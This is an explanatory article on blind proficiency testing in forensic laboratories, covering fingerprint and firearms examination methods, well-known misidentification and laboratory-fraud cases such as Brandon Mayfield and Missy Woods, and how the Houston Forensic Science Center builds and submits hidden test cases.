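# Blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories: test cases hidden in routine work

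## What forensic examiners decide and what a blind proficiency test is

A forensic laboratory examines physical evidence for the police and the courts. For some work, such as measuring the alcohol in a blood sample, examiners rely mostly on an instrument. Fingerprint and firearms examiners rely far more on their own judgement, comparing two marks by eye and deciding whether the same finger or gun made both. A wrong decision can send an innocent person to prison or let a guilty one go, so laboratories test their examiners. A blind proficiency test is a made-up case with a known answer that reaches the examiner as ordinary work. The examiner learns that it was a test only after finishing it.

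Blind proficiency tests are uncommon. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) cites surveys of US laboratories in which 98% ran some kind of proficiency test in 2014, but only 10% ran blind ones, down from more than 20% in 2002. Blind tests were more common in federal laboratories, where 39% used them, than in state, county and municipal laboratories, where 5 to 8% did.

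### From a latent print to a conclusion

The skin of the fingers, palms and soles has fine raised lines called friction ridges, and a touch can leave a copy of them in sweat and oil. A latent print is a print left by chance on an object, and it is often partial or smudged. An exemplar is a print taken from a known person under controlled conditions, with ink or a scanner.

Suppose a burglar leaves a latent print on a window frame. An officer brushes the frame with black powder, lifts the print with tape, sticks the tape to a card and notes where the print came from. If the print had been on a crowbar the burglar dropped, the officer would have sent in the crowbar, and laboratory staff would have had to develop the print. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) treats developing prints and comparing them as separate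 tasks.

Examiners compare fingerprints in four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification, or ACE-V (National Institute of Justice, *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, 2022). In the analysis, the examiner looks at the latent print alone and decides whether it has enough clear detail to compare. If it does not, the examiner records it as having no value and stops.

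If the police have a suspect, the examiner compares the latent print with that person's exemplars. If they don't, the examiner runs the latent print through an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which searches a database and returns a list of similar prints, and then decides whether any of them match. The search may miss the right person's exemplar even when it is in the database, and then even a perfect examiner cannot identify that person. The list may also include a stranger's print that looks very like the latent one, which becomes more likely the more prints the system searches. To guard against this, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which drafts forensic standards in the United States, advises a stricter second examination whenever a single identification follows an AFIS search, in its *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction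 Ridge Examination* (2019).

Next the examiner sets the latent print beside the exemplar and looks for the same details in the same relative positions. Most of these details are minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Two prints of one finger never agree exactly. Distortion, humidity, the surface and the recording medium all alter a print, as *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* explains. So the examiner has to judge whether one finger could produce the differences between the two prints.

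That judgement is the evaluation, and it ends in a conclusion. The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) gives the department's examiners three to choose from:

- **Identification:** the features correspond so well that the examiner would not expect to see the same arrangement in a print from another source.
- **Exclusion:** the features disagree enough for the examiner to conclude that the prints came from different sources.
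- **Inconclusive:** the prints hold too little clear, corresponding detail for the examiner to identify or exclude.

All three are opinions, and the department forbids its examiners to claim absolute certainty or a zero error rate. Some standards have more than three conclusions. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2023), a draft from the standards arm of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, has five, with an extra "inconclusive" on each side of the middle for evidence that leans one way. The draft's examples also show that two comparisons can be inconclusive for very different reasons. In one, the latent print is too poor to support a conclusion either way. In another, the exemplar lacks the area of skin that seems to have left the latent print, so a better exemplar could resolve the question.

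A second examiner then checks the conclusion. Laboratories differ in how much they verify, and they may make verification optional for exclusions and inconclusives. In open verification, the second examiner can see the first examiner's conclusion and marked features. In blind verification, the second examiner gets unmarked images and starts again from the analysis. If the two disagree, OSAC calls for a conflict procedure, which can bring in more examiners.

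### Bullets and cartridge cases

Firearms examiners compare marks in metal in much the same way. A gun leaves marks on each bullet it fires and on the cartridge case, the metal shell that held the bullet and the powder. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the police have recovered a gun, the examiner fires it and keeps the bullets and cases. These test fires serve the same purpose as exemplars in fingerprint work. Without a gun, the examiner can still compare items from the scene with one another.

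The examiner begins with class characteristics, the features that a manufacturer chose, such as the number and twist of the grooves in the barrel or the shape of the firing pin. If these differ, two guns were involved and the comparison ends. If they agree, the examiner views both items side by side under a comparison microscope and looks for individual characteristics, the fine marks that arose by accident in manufacture. A worn factory tool can also leave the same "subclass" marks on a whole run of guns, and the examiner has to tell these apart from marks unique to one gun. A second examiner then verifies the result.

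The usual scale of conclusions comes from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE, 1992). Its four conclusions are identification, elimination (the firearms term for exclusion), inconclusive, and unsuitable, which is for items that cannot be usefully examined. Inconclusive is divided into three kinds, depending on whether the individual marks partly agree, partly disagree, or show neither agreement nor disagreement.

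When the class characteristics agree, AFTE's *Summary of the Examination Method* reserves elimination for exceptional situations. The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023) lists "a lack of any observed microscopic similarity" among the reasons for an inconclusive result. An examiner who follows the rules and makes no mistake can therefore report an inconclusive result for two bullets fired from different guns of the same model.

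### Two kinds of error, and why casework hides both

The ground truth is whether the two items actually come from the same source, regardless of what the examiner concludes. The test's makers know it from how they made the test item. Fingerprint papers call same-source pairs "mated" and different-source pairs "nonmated".

| Examiner's conclusion | Same-source pair | Different-source pair |
|---|---|---|
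| Identification | Correct | **False positive** |
| Exclusion or elimination | **False negative** | Correct |

An inconclusive has no place in this table. It commits the examiner to neither answer, and researchers disagree about how to count it.

Each error rate has its own denominator. The false positive rate is the share of *different-source pairs* that examiners wrongly judge to be from the same source. It is easily confused with the share of *identifications* that are wrong. If an examiner compares 1,000 different-source pairs and 100 same-source pairs, and makes one false identification and 50 true ones, the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, but 1 in 51 identifications is wrong, or about 2%. The National Institute of Justice confuses the two when it explains a false positive rate of 0.1% as one mistake in every 1,000 identifications.

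In real cases nobody can fill in the table, because nobody knows which column a pair belongs to. The AAFS Standards Board describes the truth in a case as "unknown or unknowable". A conviction does not establish it either, because the jury may have relied on the examiner's testimony. Other evidence occasionally reveals a misidentification, but nobody knows what fraction of all errors is discovered this way.

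Long experience doesn't show that an examiner is accurate, because someone may compare prints for twenty years and learn the true answer in hardly any of those cases. So the Department of Justice bars its examiners from citing the number of examinations in their careers as a direct measure of accuracy. To measure error, someone has to make items whose source is known and have examiners examine them.

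### Four checks that people confuse

Laboratories and researchers use several checks with similar names. The checks differ in what the examiner knows, whether anyone knows the true answer, and how much of the work they cover.

**The declared proficiency test** is the kind that accreditation requires, and most laboratories buy it from a commercial vendor. The examiner knows that it is a test and that the vendor has the answer. A fingerprint examiner, for example, may receive a few prints and have to decide whether they are good enough to compare and what the comparison shows. The test gives a laboratory an outside score to compare with other laboratories' scores, but it is a poorer guide to daily work. Pierce (2017), in *Navigating Toward a Blind Proficiency Testing and Verification Program*, points out that a vendor has to use samples that laboratories with different protocols can all analyse,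 which tends to make them easier than casework. Neuman and colleagues add that the expected answer in firearms tests is nearly always identification or elimination, so the tests seldom show how an examiner handles evidence that supports neither.

**A blind proficiency test** also has a known answer, but the examiner believes the case is real. A few of the laboratory's quality staff, and usually a contact in the police, know it is a test. Unlike the maker of a declared test, whoever makes a blind test has to copy the difficulty and untidiness of real evidence so that the examiner doesn't recognize the test.

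In **blind verification**, a second examiner checks the evidence without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. Unlike in a blind proficiency test, the case is usually real, and the second examiner may well know that it is a verification. Mejia and colleagues note that because nobody knows the true answer, blind verification measures whether examiners are consistent, not whether they are right. Hundl and colleagues report that in eight of the Houston Forensic Science Center's first 40 blind verifications of firearms cases, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to discuss the case until they agreed. Such a disagreement shows that the evidence was hard or that someone made a mistake, but it does not show who made it, and two examiners who agree may have made the same mistake.

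A second examiner who cannot see the first opinion would plausibly catch more errors than one who can, but the evidence for this is thin. According to OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), no complete, well-designed published study has yet compared the costs and benefits of blind and open verification of fingerprints.

A **black-box study** scores examiners' conclusions on pairs of known origin without asking how they reached them. It usually aims to estimate an error rate for the discipline, whereas a proficiency test checks an examiner or a laboratory. The volunteers know that they are being studied, even when the study is called "double-blind". In the best-known fingerprint study, that term meant that the examiners did not know the answers and the researchers did not know which examiner had given which response. Such studies also test only part of the job.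 In *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, a later study whose participants also knew they were being tested, each examiner compared a single latent print with a single exemplar, and no second examiner verified the result. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* lists other differences between such studies and casework, including cleaner prints and a mix of same-source and different-source pairs that may not match what laboratories receive. Error rates in daily work may therefore differ from the published ones.

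### What a hidden test reaches besides the examiner's eye

An examiner can compare two prints correctly and the laboratory can still get the case wrong. Someone may mislabel the evidence at intake, store it badly, overlook part of what the police asked for, or put the wrong name in the report. Test prints sent by a vendor skip these stages of casework, while a blind test goes through nearly all of them, from the property room to the final report, which the laboratory then withholds.

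In one of the Houston cases, the quality staff submitted a made-up drug case and ticked a box on the form to request fingerprint work on the packaging as well. The supervisor missed the tick, and so did the analyst, whose job included a second check for it. The analyst went ahead and tested the drugs, which made the fingerprint work impossible. No declared drug test would have caught this, since the chemistry was fine. The laboratory then had the technicians who deliver evidence look for the tick too. Hundl and colleagues describe similar uses. A hidden case can show whether staff collect DNA from an object before they treat it for prints, and if a refrigerator fails, the test samples inside it can show what happened to the real ones.

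Hidden tests may also catch misconduct. An analyst who usually cuts corners can work carefully on a declared test. Mejia and colleagues count blind testing among the few methods that can expose such misconduct.

Because a hidden test covers so much of a laboratory's process, its results are harder to interpret. Where a second examiner verifies every comparison, as in Houston's firearms section, the test measures the conclusion that both examiners settled on. That conclusion can be correct even if the first examiner was wrong, so the error rate is not comparable with that of a black-box study in which each examiner works alone. Houston's hidden tests also don't cover searches of state and federal systems. To keep made-up cases from contaminating real investigations, the laboratory searches its test prints only in the local fingerprint database and keeps its test cartridge cases out of the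 national ballistics network.

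## The misidentifications and laboratory failures that led to calls for hidden tests

The best-documented fingerprint error in the United States followed the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, which killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Near one of the stations, the Spanish National Police found a stolen van containing a plastic bag of detonators. They sent images of latent prints from the bag and the van abroad through Interpol. After searching a national database, the FBI Laboratory wrongly identified one of the prints from the bag as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, interviewed about 70 people to find out why the error happened and published its account in 2006.

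### How the FBI identified Brandon Mayfield

Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print unit, marked seven minutiae on the print and ran it through the bureau's AFIS, which held the prints of more than 47 million people. The system returned 20 candidates from the file of criminal arrests, with Mayfield's left index finger ranked fourth. His prints were in the file because police had arrested him as a teenager on a burglary charge that came to nothing. On 16 March Green decided that the two prints matched and, as was usual in the unit, did not compare the remaining candidates. He then knew the candidate only by a number, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*.

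Michael Wieners, the unit chief, viewed the two images on Green's screen and said the comparison looked good. For the formal verification he chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, who confirmed the identification on 19 March. Wieners then went over the result with both men but did not do a full examination himself. The upper left part of the latent print did not match Mayfield's finger. Wieners later said this had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate touch.

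Two more examiners looked at the prints informally. Both noticed differences as well as similarities, but neither had time for a proper comparison. One of them did not believe there had been a separate touch, and recalled that he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing.

The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that linked him to the bombing and no record of recent foreign travel. Investigators still trusted the fingerprint match. They supposed that he had travelled under a false name, or that he had touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain.

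On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Within two days the FBI Laboratory answered that it was absolutely confident in its identification, without finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. Wieners went to Madrid on 21 April to explain the identification. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity but also several differences, including in the upper left part of the print. Wieners offered an explanation for each difference. He left with the impression that the Spanish would accept the identification, but two Spanish officials who were there later said they had agreed only to look again.

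The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, after reporters began asking about an American suspect. He denied that the print was his. The court appointed an independent examiner, Kenneth Moses, who agreed with the FBI on 19 May. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. None of the laboratory's own checks had found the error. It was discovered because the Spanish police held the same print, disagreed with the FBI, and found the man who had left it.

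### Why four experienced examiners agreed

The Spanish police had found the true source, so investigators could compare the latent print with both men's exemplars, which is rarely possible after a misidentification. Green had charted 15 minutiae that Mayfield's finger seemed to share with the latent print. Ten of them also corresponded, at least roughly, to details on Daoud's finger. The Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* identifies this unusual similarity as a major cause of the error. It attributes the examiners' encounter with such a similar print to the search of so large a database. Ken Smith, a fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a certification board, told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in that time, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

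The other five minutiae matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They lay in blurred or ambiguous parts of the latent print, and the investigators concluded that Green saw them there only because he had seen them in Mayfield's exemplar. They called this circular reasoning. The best evidence for it comes from the seven minutiae that Green marked for the database search, before he had seen Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit it better, though his first reading of four of those five had been correct.

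Green and Wieners also relied on much smaller details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. None of these matched Daoud's finger either. Wieners had found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive", but the dots appeared in only one of two prints that the army had taken from the same finger on the same day. The examiners counted the small details that agreed with Mayfield's print and attributed the others to distortion. They also found an explanation for every larger difference, because under the laboratory's rule a single unexplained difference ruled out an identification. Some of the explanations were plausible individually, but together they required a remarkable series of coincidences.

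Several members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought that knowing Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations, but the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to say so. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, colleagues described him as independent-minded, and Moses had made the same mistake without being an FBI colleague. But Moses knew what the FBI had concluded, and he later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His mistake is therefore weak evidence of what an examiner who had not heard the first opinion would have decided. The unit's record gives more reason to doubt its verification. Wieners had been chief since 2001, and in thousands of identifications he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier.

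The laboratory did not know Mayfield's religion when it made the identification. By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. The investigators thought that this probably made them slower to reconsider, and Wieners admitted that they might have been more sceptical about someone with a blander background. (Researchers later used the Mayfield story in an experiment on other examiners.)

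After the error, Green, Wieners and Massey all passed a declared proficiency test from a commercial vendor without a mistake. The Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* records that they also successfully completed an exercise of 1,068 comparisons. But a review of ten of Green's old cases found an identification he had missed in a fraud case in 2000. The three men could plainly compare fingerprints when they knew they were being scored, but the declared test could not show how they would treat a tempting candidate print in an urgent case, with a colleague's opinion already on record.

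The examiners had not broken any rule either. The standards that governed the examination filled 11 pages, much of it repetitive, and did not forbid circular reasoning or require notes of differences. The Inspector General recommended stricter standards and fuller notes. The office also proposed something close to a hidden test, in which the laboratory would slip decoy pairs that did not match into a small share of all verifications, so that a verifier could never be sure that a colleague had already made an identification. The decoys would have to be hard to tell from real matches, but one of the office's consultants warned that examiners rarely come across such pairs.

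### Shirley McKie and the Scottish fingerprint office

In 1997, police investigating the murder of Marion Ross in Kilmarnock, Scotland, found a latent print on a door frame inside her house. Examiners at the Scottish Criminal Record Office attributed it to Shirley McKie, a detective on the case. McKie swore that she had never gone into the house. Prosecutors charged her with perjury, and a jury acquitted her in 1999 after two American examiners testified that the print was not hers.

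Colleagues had checked the identification, and four examiners from the office stood by it. An innocent suspect told that an expert has found his fingerprint can do little except deny it. McKie found outside experts who contradicted the office, but the official finding that she had been right came only in 2011.

That finding came from the Fingerprint Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Sir Anthony Campbell. According to the Open University's summary, the inquiry attributed the misidentification to human error and inadequate procedures and found no police conspiracy. It also recommended that courts treat fingerprint evidence as opinion, not fact. In a news report archived by News Sniffer, Campbell described the examiners' conclusions as "genuinely held". He also found that the same office had misidentified a second print in the case, which it had attributed to the murdered woman.

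The police had compared the print on the door frame with those of McKie and a small group of others who might have had a reason to be at the scene, rather than searching millions of prints. A close look-alike in so small a group would be a great coincidence. Two errors in one investigation also suggest a fault in how the office read difficult prints. A hidden test, in which smudged prints from known fingers were sent in as ordinary cases, would have shown whether examiners claimed identifications that the prints could not support. Verification inside the office could not show this as well, because the verifiers had the same training and habits.

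### Stephan Cowans and the Boston fingerprint unit

In 1997 a man shot and wounded a Boston police officer, Gregory Gallagher, and left a fingerprint on a glass mug. The police department's fingerprint unit matched it to Stephan Cowans. Cowans received a sentence of 35 to 50 years and had served more than six when DNA tests on evidence from the crime suggested that he was not the gunman.

A judge ordered a new trial in January 2004, and despite the DNA results, the prosecutor, David Meier, planned to retry Cowans based on the thumbprint. Two days later Meier told the judge that the match "was a mistake", according to the Innocence Project's *Stephan Cowans*. He dropped the charges in February. The city later paid Cowans $3.2 million (HeraldNet, 2006).

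Boston's new police commissioner, Kathleen O'Toole, asked those briefing her whether they were talking about "shoddy work or police corruption". Lavoie (2005), in *Boston police to reopen fingerprint lab after overhaul*, reports that she shut down the fingerprint unit while a grand jury looked into the case. The State Police had been checking the unit's conclusions since February, according to Police1, and O'Toole told reporters that the unit did not meet the industry standard.

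An outside consultant found that the unit could handle property crimes but lacked the skills for violent ones, and blamed the department's lack of a proper training programme, not the employees. The Sun Journal quotes the consultant's report as saying that "maintaining the status quo" had become the unit's first job. Whatever happened in the Cowans case, such a weakness affects many cases, so even a modest programme of hidden tests should find it. A well-made declared test might have found it too. Either kind of test would have needed prints as hard as those from violent crimes, because easy ones would only have confirmed that the unit could do the work it already did well.

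### The Houston police crime laboratory

The Houston police laboratory's problems were mostly in DNA testing and serology, the older science of blood typing. In November 2002 a local television station, KHOU, broadcast a series in which outside experts criticised its DNA work. State auditors inspected the laboratory the next month and found poorly trained analysts, bad records and a leaking roof. The police department then closed the DNA section.

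In one of these cases, a jury convicted the teenager Josiah Sutton of rape in 1999. The laboratory had reported that his DNA matched the evidence and that only 1 person in 694,000 would match. William Thompson, a criminologist who reviewed the file, explained that this figure described how rare Sutton's own profile was. But the evidence was a mixture of several people's DNA, and about 1 black man in 15 could have been included as a possible contributor by chance. A new test excluded Sutton, and he left prison in 2003 at 21, according to Government Technology's *Houston PD Crime Lab Upgrades After Critical Investigation*.

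The city hired Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to investigate. His team reviewed more than 1,100 DNA cases from 1987 to 2002 and found "severe and pervasive problems" in more than two dozen of them, including three in which a defendant faced the death penalty. Inadequate training was among the causes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Texas Review Finds Severe and Pervasive Problems in DNA Testing*. Bromwich also found that two drug analysts had "dry-labbed" four cases, reporting results for tests they had not done.

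In all, four men whom the laboratory's failures had helped to convict were exonerated, after losing more than 50 years between them. There may have been others, because the $5.3 million investigation did not examine how much bad laboratory work had affected each conviction. In the Innocence Project's *Houston lab probe leads to more questions*, Bromwich calls for someone to examine this.

A simple test could have found faults this common. A made-up rape case with a known mixture of two people's DNA would have shown whether analysts could interpret a mixture and give an honest figure for it. An ordinary inspection might also have found the faults years earlier, but the laboratory was not accredited and its DNA section had no outside review until 2002. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over from the police laboratory in 2014, now runs hidden tests, which the police laboratory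 did not.

### Yvonne Woods and fifteen years of altered data

Accreditation did not prevent fraud at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, where Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked as a DNA analyst from 1994 to 2023. In June 2026 she pleaded guilty to four felonies, including cybercrime and perjury, for conduct between 2008 and 2023, according to the First Judicial District Attorney's Office's *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (2026). A judge sentenced her in September to ten years in prison, according to Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced to prison in DNA scandal* (2026).

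The authorities accused Woods of changing and leaving out data to get through testing faster, according to AP's *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal*. Prosecutors said that she had left out signs of contamination and that her false reports had gone to 24 law enforcement agencies, according to Wu's *Crime lab analyst altered DNA evidence in hundreds of cases, prosecutors say*. An analyst who sees contamination has to investigate it and often repeat the test, so leaving out the signs would have let her finish cases sooner.

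Her work had passed the usual checks for years. The FBI's quality standards for DNA laboratories require each analyst to take two external proficiency tests a year, and a second analyst to review the technical work in every case. But a reviewer works from the data in the file, which she had altered, and she had every reason to follow the procedure when she knew she was being tested. Colleagues questioned her work in 2014 and again in 2018. After the second complaint, the bureau took her off casework for a time and then let her return.

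An intern finally uncovered the problem in September 2023. The bureau had asked the intern to study how useful certain swabs from sexual assault kits were, and the intern found an anomaly in Woods's old cases, according to the Colorado Bureau of Investigation's *Report of Investigation* (2024). The bureau then reviewed more than 10,000 of her cases, Westword's *Disgraced Colorado crime analyst's case review is six months delayed* reports.

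Hidden tests would have had a fair chance of catching her sooner, though not at once. Suppose that she altered the data in 500 of 10,000 cases and treated hidden cases like any others. There would then have been a 5% chance that she altered the data in any one hidden case, and a 64% chance that she did so in at least one of 20. The laboratory could have improved the odds by sending her samples that tempt an analyst to cut corners, such as a swab with a trace of contamination. It would also have had to check her data, not only her final report, because a report can be right even when the analyst has deleted data.

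### What the scientific reviews asked for, and the replies

Before the Mayfield error, the FBI Laboratory had called fingerprint identification the "gold standard" of forensic science, and many examiners claimed their method had no errors. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General called the case a watershed. Two scientific bodies then examined the whole field.

In 2009, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The committee wrote that a zero error rate for fingerprint analysis was not scientifically plausible. It wanted every laboratory to be accredited and every examiner to be certified, with proficiency testing among the conditions. It also asked laboratories for quality controls that would identify mistakes, fraud and bias. Blind proficiency testing would help identify all three, but none of the committee's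 13 recommendations required it.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, used the term "test-blind" in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) for tests that examiners do not know are tests. The council wanted such tests "vigorously pursued" and expected them to be in wide use within five years, at least in large laboratories. It thought requiring them was not yet realistic because nobody had designed and evaluated the procedures. Until then, it wrote, juries should learn that when examiners know they are being tested, the results probably make them look more accurate than they are. The council also reported that the head of a commercial testing company had said the forensic community preferred easy tests.

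After the 2009 report, the president of the International Association for Identification, the main professional body for fingerprint examiners, advised members not to claim a zero error rate. The 2016 report met with much more resistance. The National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, accused the council of usurping the role of the courts. The FBI objected to what it considered broad and unsupported assertions, and Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on what evidence courts should admit. AFTE, the firearms examiners' association, complained that the council had ignored much of the research in that field. In 2021 the Justice Department published a statement rejecting the view that only black-box studies can establish error rates.

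These replies were mainly about the council's tests of scientific validity and their consequences in court, and contained little argument against blind proficiency testing itself. A laboratory could reject everything the council wrote about admitting firearms evidence and still send its own examiners hidden test cases.

### Which of these faults a hidden test can catch

Hidden tests are best at detecting faults that recur. An untrained unit or a careless procedure affects many cases, so even a few test cases will probably be affected. Hidden tests can also detect bias if they include something that could cause it, such as a case file that points firmly at the wrong person. Invented results are harder to detect because an analyst who has tested nothing can still guess correctly. If nearly every white powder that the police submit as cocaine is cocaine, a report written without testing a hidden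 cocaine sample will be correct, so the test has to include a powder that is not what the police say it is.

Hidden tests would probably miss a mistaken match between look-alike prints, as in the Mayfield case. By the time of the Inspector General's report, the FBI had made about 1,200 identifications from AFIS searches, and only Mayfield's was known to be wrong. The true number of errors is uncertain, since nobody had re-examined most of the others. But if the rate were 1 in 1,200, a series of 100 hidden cases that led to identifications from the same database would have only about an 8% chance of producing such an error. The chance is even lower for a laboratory that searches its test prints only in a small local database, as Houston does. Such a laboratory could look for close non-matches and build tests around them, if it could find enough.

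The similarity between the prints was only part of the cause of the Mayfield error. Green revised his reading of the latent print to fit the exemplar, and he and his colleagues explained away the remaining differences. An examiner who does this with one very similar print may well do it with less similar ones, which a laboratory can make for test cases.

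## How a hidden test case is made and sent through the laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center runs the best-documented hidden testing programme in any forensic laboratory. The programme began in September 2015 with four made-up drink-driving cases, each a kit of blood tubes. The center added firearms and drugs that December, DNA and the development of latent prints in October 2016, print comparison and mobile phones in November 2017, and audio and video in June 2018. Hundl and colleagues, writing as insiders, recommend adding sections gradually because each could learn from the mistakes of the one before.

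The center's examiners know that the programme exists. A Houston Forensic Science Center press release (2015) announced that analysts in three of its nine disciplines no longer knew whether they were doing real casework or taking a test. OSAC advises laboratories to tell analysts that they will receive hidden tests, but not which cases are tests. Knowing this may make examiners more careful with all their work, which is good for the laboratory. However, Houston's results therefore describe people who know that any case could be a test, and examiners elsewhere may be less careful.

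### Inventing the crime

The center's quality division makes the cases. It reports directly to the executives and is separate from the sections that examine evidence. Before a section joined the programme, the division studied that section's ordinary work to learn what the police send, how they package it, which offences are involved and how officers word their requests.

For each case, the staff fill in a worksheet with the suspect's name, date of birth and address, and the type, date and time of the offence. They take the name from a website that generates false identities and choose a street address in Houston from an online map. A drink-driving case also needs a made-up Texas driving licence number.

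The police case number has to be genuine. Houston's police number their cases in sequence, so an examiner can tell from the number roughly how old a case is, and one that was out of order would look suspicious. The police department therefore lets the quality division reserve numbers in its records system, close to the supposed date of the offence. This arrangement is described in *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article based largely on interviews with the center's managers. (*Daubert* is the 1993 Supreme Court decision that told judges to consider the error rates of scientific evidence.)

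The story also has to fit what examiners know about local crime. Mejia and colleagues note that examiners know which drugs usually come from which neighbourhoods, and which officers make only large seizures. A mobile phone also needs a history that an analyst would believe, so the division has bought cheap prepaid phones and asked personal contacts to call and text them for a while.

### From the property room to the examiner

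On the day of submission, the staff enter the case in the police department's evidence system. They or the center's evidence technicians then take the sealed package to the police property room, where it gets the same kind of printed barcode label as real evidence. Drugs go to the department's separate narcotics intake.

Most evidence stays in the property room until somebody requests an analysis. Examiners can see who made the request, so it has to come from a real officer. At first the quality division emailed an officer to ask for one. Several officers have since allowed the division to submit requests in their names through the laboratory's online portal. The division tells the officer each time, so that the officer will know about the case if an examiner phones with a question. Blood kits and cards with lifted prints need no request, because the laboratory has agreed with the police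 to collect and analyse them automatically.

Case managers bring the evidence to the laboratory. They belong to a division that the center set up in late 2015, after Itiel Dror, who studies cognitive bias, trained its analysts. Case managers answer most questions from the police and pass technical ones to a supervisor, so examiners seldom speak to investigators. This is mainly to keep examiners from hearing, for example, that a suspect has confessed. It also protects the hidden tests, since an examiner who never talks to the detective cannot learn from that conversation that there is no investigation.

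How much an examiner learns about a case varies by section. Blood analysts could once read the whole police file, but now see only a numbered tube and the type of offence. DNA analysts may still need the full report, for instance to learn which part of a shirt an attacker touched. Examiners in the other sections can usually see the type, date and place of the offence and the names of the complainant and any suspect, because the records software could not hide these fields.

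Some people in the laboratory have to know which cases are tests. The people who deliver the blood tubes know, so that they never put two test samples in the same rack of 30. The print section's supervisor usually has a list too, because an examiner who received two cases with prints from the same donor might recognise them. Sometimes the quality division withholds the list, and the print cases go to examiners at random. The case manager who assigns firearms evidence does not know which cases are tests.

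### Fixing the true answer

The correct result is easiest to establish for blood alcohol, because a vendor sells tubes of human blood with a certified alcohol content. The quality staff remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in an ordinary police kit. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, the center has used samples without alcohol and samples at five concentrations, from 0.08 (the legal limit for driving in Texas) to 0.25 grams per 100 millilitres. The analyst passes if the vendor's figure lies within the margin of uncertainty around the reported result.

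**Drugs.** The division first bought pure drugs and mixed them with other powders. It later used drugs that the police were about to destroy, which look more like what the section usually receives. A supervisor analyses these beforehand, so the "known" answer is itself a laboratory result. An analyst once reported both cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to be pure cocaine. A second analysis confirmed this, and the division had probably contaminated the sample while preparing it.

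To make a test of developing fingerprints, staff wipe an object such as a can or a crowbar with alcohol to remove old prints. A volunteer then gets skin oil on their fingers and handles the object. A touch does not always leave a usable print, so an analyst who develops none still passes if they used the right techniques in the right order.

**Comparing prints.** Volunteers press their fingers on a smooth surface, sometimes lightly or with a twist to distort the print. The staff then lift the prints onto police cards, as an officer would at a crime scene, and add a sketch of where each print supposedly came from. The volunteers' known prints are stored under false names in the local fingerprint database (AFIS). The Harris County sheriff's office, which controls the database, allows the center five such records at a time. The section had ten print examiners in early 2019, so each volunteer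 could supply at most ten cases, one per examiner, before the division needed a new volunteer.

An examiner passes by reporting the right false name. If the examiner reports no match, a manager checks the list of candidates from the search. If the right name was not on the list, the examiner still passes, because the search missed it. Most of these cases do not test a full comparison. In Houston, a match from the database is preliminary. A second examiner checks it, the police receive the name as a lead, and a full comparison follows only on request. By the end of 2018, examiners had completed 107 hidden comparison cases, and only six had gone on to a full comparison.

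**Bullets and cartridge cases.** The manager of the firearms section makes these test cases with an employee who does no comparisons. They fire guns that the police plan to destroy, guns belonging to staff, or guns from the laboratory's collection. For a hard case, they may use two guns of the same make and model. Bullets fired into a water tank are much cleaner than bullets that have hit a wall or a body, so they have also tried firing into other targets, including a cow's liver.

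When a case involves more than one gun, they mark the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen. Examiners number the items in their own way and do not notice the ink, which the quality division later uses to tell which gun fired each item. Neuman and colleagues had to leave out 12 of 570 results because someone had forgotten to mark the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. The manager re-examined these bullets and could not tell which gun had fired them.

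The manager also examines the items before submission and decides which conclusions the marks can support. The expected answer for a mangled fragment, for example, is that it is unfit for comparison, regardless of which gun fired it. Although the gun used is a recorded fact, the expected answer is the opinion of the manager, who heads the section under test and also reviews the results. PCAST wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee such tests.

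The division scores firearms work by the case. If an examiner gets nine out of ten cartridge cases right, the whole case counts as wrong. Neuman and colleagues counted each comparison separately, so error rates calculated in these two ways cannot be compared.

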